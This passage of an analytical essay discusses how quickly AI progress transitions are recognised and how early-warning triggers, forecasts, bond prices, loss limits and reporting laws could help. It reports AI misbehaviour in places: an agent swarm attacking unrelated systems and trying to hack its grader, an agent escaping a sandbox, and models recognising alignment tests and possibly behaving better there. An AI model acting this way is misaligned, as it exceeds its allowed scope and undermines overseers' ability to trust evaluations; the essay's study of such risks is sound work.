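The committee could compromise by fixing the test and letting the markers change. For example, it could declare a transition when progress over a full year is at least 1.5 times as fast as over the previous two years, and this holds whichever single company is excluded. To join old and new benchmarks into one series, it would have to run some of the same models on both. The result would still depend on the definition. If nostalgebraist is right that the 2024 speed-up happened mainly at OpenAI, the industry as a whole might have failed the test that year once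 OpenAI was excluded.

### The case for several dates

A committee can publish a range instead of a single date when analysts disagree about when one event happened. A range suits the speed-up in benchmark scores between February and October 2024, for example, because the estimates come from similar data and probably describe the same change.

A range is misleading when the dates belong to different events. "Between April 2024 and February 2026" would suggest a single transition with an uncertain date. The evidence better fits three separate changes: OpenAI's capability scores in 2024, Anthropic's in late 2025, and OpenAI's pretraining in early 2026. They may all be part of a longer development, but an average would give the wrong date for each.

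Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell, who developed the NBER's early method, sometimes handled scattered turning points by placing the date towards the end of the transition. Stock and Watson could not find a mathematical form for this rule. It would be even harder to apply to AI, because nobody knows whether the current transition has ended.

Separate dates also serve different users. An economist studying young workers needs to know when models became useful in particular occupations, while someone checking Anthropic's precautions needs to know when the company's own research sped up. The disadvantage is that people can still pick the date they like. To make that harder, the committee could publish each date with its definition, interval and data vintage. One entry might read: "Best ECI scores, change of pace, 8 April 2024, 90% interval March 2023 to August 2024, data from December 2025." When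 Epoch AI split its September 2026 data at the release of the first reasoning models, the committee would have kept this entry and added a second for September 2024, marked as a date chosen beforehand.

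## What do these delays mean for early-warning systems?

While a transition goes unrecognised, AI keeps improving, so a late warning leaves less time to act. Suppose time horizons double every 105 days, which is within the range of three to five months that METR first suggested for 2024. If recognition takes L days, time horizons grow in the meantime by a factor of

2^(L / 105)

The public learned of the break in OpenAI's loss nine months late, long enough for time horizons to grow about sixfold. METR published Anthropic's break after thirteen months, long enough for them to grow about fourteenfold. If a model could complete ten-hour tasks at the break, its successors would be completing 60-hour or 140-hour tasks by the time anyone outside the company heard about it.

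### How far below the danger level a trigger must be

People also need time to respond, for example to secure a model's weights against theft. If the response takes R days, the warning has to come early enough to cover both delays:

trigger = danger level / 2^((L + R) / 105)

Suppose models become dangerous when they can complete tasks that take a skilled person a working month (about 167 hours), and the response takes three months.

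| Recognition lag | Where it occurred | Growth during the lag | Trigger needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | Announcement of Claude Mythos Preview | 1.3-fold | 69 hours |
| 9 months | Break in OpenAI's loss | 6-fold | 15 hours |
| 13 months | Break in Anthropic's index | 14-fold | 7 hours |
| 20 months | ECI break of April 2024 | 56-fold | 1.6 hours |

With a nine-month lag, the trigger has to be at about one-eleventh of the danger level. Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly reached that trigger by February 2026, with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. On a scale where progress is roughly linear, such as the ECI, the trigger has to be a fixed number of points below the danger level. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, allowing nine months for recognition and three for response requires a margin of 14 points.

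The three longer lags in the table are for changes of pace, which take longer to establish than levels. A system that watches only for a level of ability could use a much higher trigger, as long as someone tests each model promptly and reports the result. But it would need a margin for measurement error. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 went up to 66 hours, 5.5 times the central estimate. Allowing for an error that large would lower the trigger as much as another eight and a half months of delay.

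The calculation assumes that time horizons track the danger, that somebody knows the dangerous level, and that the response works as soon as it is complete. None of these is certain, and 167 hours is only an illustration. The calculation also assumes a constant pace, which is wrong in the most important case, an acceleration. If the pace doubles at the start of the nine-month lag, the twelve months contain seven doublings instead of three and a half. The trigger then has to be set at roughly 80 minutes, about 1/124 of the danger level instead of 1/11.

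### The cost of false alarms

A trigger that low would probably go off long before there was any danger. Acting on it could lose a developer customers, delay useful products and make people less willing to believe the next warning. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calling even a six-week delay "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But demanding fewer false alarms lengthens the detection delay.

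The best trigger depends on how the two kinds of mistake compare. If acting unnecessarily costs C and failing to act in time costs H, it is worth acting once the probability of danger exceeds

C / (C + H)

If the two costs are equal, this is 50%. If failing to act is 19 times as costly, it is 5%.

A similar rule gives the best date to act. Suppose each month of acting too early causes a loss of E and each month of acting too late causes a loss of T. The expected loss is lowest on the date by which the probability that the danger has arrived is E / (E + T). Take a forecast centred 24 months from now, with normally distributed error and a standard deviation of nine months. Someone who thinks a month's lateness is nine times as bad as a month's earliness should act at the 10% point, about 12 months from now, while someone who agrees on all the evidence but thinks the two are equally bad should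 wait the full 24 months.

The date rule is based on the assumption that harm builds up month by month. If being even a day late could cause an irreversible catastrophe, following the rule would mean acting too late.

Developers can make false alarms less disruptive by responding in stages. Extra testing and tighter security disrupt development fairly little, so a low probability of danger is enough to justify them. Halting a training run is much more disruptive and needs stronger evidence. Starting the first stage at a low probability would also give analysts time to gather that evidence.

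### Would people agree that an alarm had gone off?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event would persuade everyone that it was time to act. Artificial general intelligence is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can.

Yudkowsky started from an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two actors sat with the student and ignored the smoke, only 10% did. People judge whether to worry partly by watching others, who may be hiding their own worry. A fire alarm may be weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is. On Yudkowsky's account, the alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so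 nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky expected no shared warning signal for AI. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can think it is far away. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. Researchers could also respond to each new result by pointing out what the system still couldn't do. Yudkowsky concluded that people who wait for an unmistakable sign will wait too long.

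Katja Grace, who led the 2017 survey of AI researchers, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). Grace accepted that being in a group can stop people from reacting, but doubted that a fire alarm was the only remedy or that alarms work mainly in the way he described. People often ignore real fire alarms. They also act on many dangers that have no alarm, as evidence builds up and others begin to speak out. On this view, a series of weaker signals could be enough to prompt action, particularly if people found it less embarrassing to show concern.

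The events of 2026 give each of them some support. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, but acknowledged that the incident was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Yudkowsky expected this kind of ambiguity. Even Anthropic's threshold, which the company designed as a warning, led to a declaration in November whose factual basis outsiders still dispute.

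Companies nevertheless acted without a shared alarm, as Grace's argument would suggest. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI also said it was slowing the scaling of some of its most advanced training runs. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. These steps were limited, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

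### Earlier signals from inside the companies

Developers can see a change in their own research months before outsiders can. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. If he was right, his warning came within about three months of the change. But readers could not check his claim against the company's records, and METR later dated the start of Anthropic's faster progress to October 2025.

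Cotra has proposed measures that would make such warnings easier to check. One, according to Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, is the share of a company's code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. The more familiar measure, the share of code that AI writes, can approach 100% while people still check every line. A rise in Cotra's measure would show that staff were also handing over the checking. The rise would appear almost immediately, without waiting for a new model. But it could mislead, because a company in a hurry might relax its review rules before the AI was reliable enough.

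Cotra would also like to know how much higher-level decision-making companies hand over to AI, and would like them to run randomised trials of their internal tools. A trial could separate a tool's effect from the enthusiasm of the people who choose to use it, though a careful trial takes time.

Cotra also proposes that companies publish their highest internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. This would expose a company that released only slightly improved models while keeping a much stronger one for itself. If time horizons doubled every 105 days, they would grow at most 1.8-fold between quarterly reports, compared with sixfold during a nine-month lag. The internal scores would still have the weaknesses of the underlying benchmarks.

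Anthropic has begun to publish some internal figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures while working inside the company.

Deciding who else should see such data is harder. Companies could send figures to an organisation that publishes only an industry total, but Cotra thinks there are so few leading companies that people would guess each one's figures. A government agency could collect the data in confidence, as central banks do from financial institutions, but Cotra doubts that a small agency with few technical staff could interpret the evidence quickly or convince the public. Public disclosure has limits too, as with the redactions in METR's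 study of Anthropic.

Testing a model before staff use it would give an even earlier signal, and the only one of these that comes before the model can do damage inside the company. But a model may behave differently in a test. METR's *Notes* summarises research by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, who had AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests (which check whether a model behaves as intended) and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that recognises an alignment test might behave better there than at work, which would make good results less reassuring, though bad results would still be worth acting on.

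### Forecasts fixed in advance

Forecasts can help by recording in advance what people would count as a warning, which makes the evidence harder to explain away later. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot survey of 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general questions. The organisers asked for the probability that the pace of AI progress would triple before 2029. They defined this as a two-year period in which effective compute grew by at least the same factor as in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

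The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The organisers then asked both groups what their forecasts would be if tests showed AI outperforming human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, and the medians became 20.5% and 18%. That result would bring the groups much closer, mostly by persuading the superforecasters. Their odds would rise by a factor of about 2.5, so the result would be useful evidence but far too weak to serve as an alarm. Neither group thought that AI beating people on day-long tasks would change their forecasts much, because many already expected it to do so by 2027.

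The survey was small, and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians are fragile. A larger effort, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, asks 100 to 200 experts, economists and superforecasters about events between six months and five years ahead. One question is whether companies will report slower hiring because of AI. Over time, the panel can show whose view of AI has predicted events best. Cotra finds the panel promising because it can cover much more than benchmark scores.

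Forecasts of test scores also have to specify how hard the testers will try. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate predictions for agents with basic scaffolds and agents with optimised tools and prompts. Without that distinction, readers could mistake gains from a better scaffold for faster improvement in the model.

### What bond prices could reveal

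Financial prices have almost no publication lag, and nobody revises them afterwards. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save for the future, and so do people who expect to be dead. With less saving, borrowers have to offer higher rates. A standard equation for this is

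r = ρ + δ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly probability of extinction, g is expected growth in consumption, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1, raising expected growth from 1.5% to 6% a year adds 4.5 percentage points to the interest rate. A 3% yearly risk of extinction adds 3 percentage points. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that long-term rates were too low for investors to be expecting either outcome within about thirty years.

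The argument covers both good and bad outcomes, but a rise in interest rates would not show which one investors expected. A small probability would also be hard to detect. If investors gave a 5% chance to growth 10 percentage points above normal, expected growth would rise by half a point and so, roughly, would the interest rate. A change in government borrowing or central-bank policy could easily have a similar effect. Investors may also know less than developers do, and those who expect a catastrophe have little reason to bet on it, since they could not spend the winnings.

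In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested how US bond yields responded to major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected bonds and corporate bonds fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In their simple economic model, this means that investors lowered their growth expectations or saw less chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or extraordinary abundance.

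A growing belief in transformative AI should produce the opposite. But yields react to surprises, so the test measures how a release changed investors' beliefs, not what they believed beforehand. If investors already expected a great deal, a good model could still disappoint them. There were also few major releases, and other economic news arrived in the same weeks.

Share prices also respond quickly but can be even harder to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced steps to slow development, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Investors might have expected the slowdown to be harmless, to prevent a costly accident, or to reassure governments.

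### Limits on pretraining loss

In late November, OpenAI proposed using an early marker as a limit on development. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss. A loss of 0.76 gives a perplexity of about 2.1, which means the model's predictions are on average about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely fragments of text.

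*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a proposal in which companies would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them. OpenAI's chief executive and president backed the idea a week later. Constantin points out that their post did not specify what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

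One large advantage of loss as a warning is that a developer can monitor it during training and could stop a run before the model is finished. The public benefits only if the developer reports the loss promptly, which did not happen with the break of February 2026.

Loss is less useful for judging which models are dangerous. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply for Anthropic, gives the example of GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. A company could also respond to a limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some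 recent incidents.

A limit would also give developers, who normally want a low loss, a reason to want a high one. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text that contains a Z, because it gives that letter a probability of zero, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch this trick, but they would find it harder to judge a company that changed its tokenizer or training objective for reasons that might be genuine.

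Unused methods could also accumulate while a limit was in force. If the company later broke the limit, or the industry relaxed it, those methods could produce a sudden jump in ability. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because it would allow more time, but they want third-party enforcement and further limits on pretraining research. They think that, even with a cap on loss, existing base models may be good enough that further training could produce an AI researcher better than any human.

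Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are more directly related to the danger but harder to measure. METR's estimates for Anthropic varied so widely that a company and its auditor could easily disagree about whether AI had doubled the speed of the company's research.

### A waiting period instead of a measured limit

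Anthropic has adopted a simpler rule for its own research. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said the period could grow over time. According to Parekh, Amodei proposes that legislation set the wait at 60 to 90 days.

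A waiting period is easier to enforce than a limit on ability, because an auditor mainly has to check dates. The company could still argue about which models advance the frontier or when training ended. A 14-day wait is much longer than the 24-hour review that Anthropic held before staff began using Mythos Preview, but far shorter than the nine months or more that outsiders needed to establish that the pace had changed. If time horizons doubled every 105 days, they would grow by about 10% in 14 days and 80% in 90.

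The wait can therefore give testers time to examine a particular model, but it is too short for analysts to learn whether research has sped up. Amodei's proposal to embed outside evaluators permanently may help more with that. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and evaluators already inside would not have to start by gathering a year's worth of records. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks.

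### What developers already have to report

Current law covers some of these signals, and the table lists the main European and US duties. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The California duties in the table apply in full only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

| Rule | What the developer reports | Deadline |
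|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model whose training passes 10^25 FLOP | Two weeks after passing it or learning that it will |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | First report on a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
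| California's SB 53 | A summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally | Every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule |
| California's SB 53 | A public report on a new frontier model | By the time of release |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

Under the EU code, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious security breach (such as the theft of a model's weights), and ten days to report a death.

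Most of these deadlines are short, but they start when a developer crosses a compute threshold, discovers an incident or releases a model. None of the rules in the table specifically requires a developer to report that its research has sped up. California's quarterly summary comes closest, because it covers models that the developer uses but has not released. If a developer's risk assessment included a speedup in its research, state officials could learn of it within about three months.

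The public could wait much longer, because SB 53 exempts the incident reports and the quarterly summaries from California's public-records law. From January 2027, the state's emergency office will publish an anonymised summary of incidents once a year.
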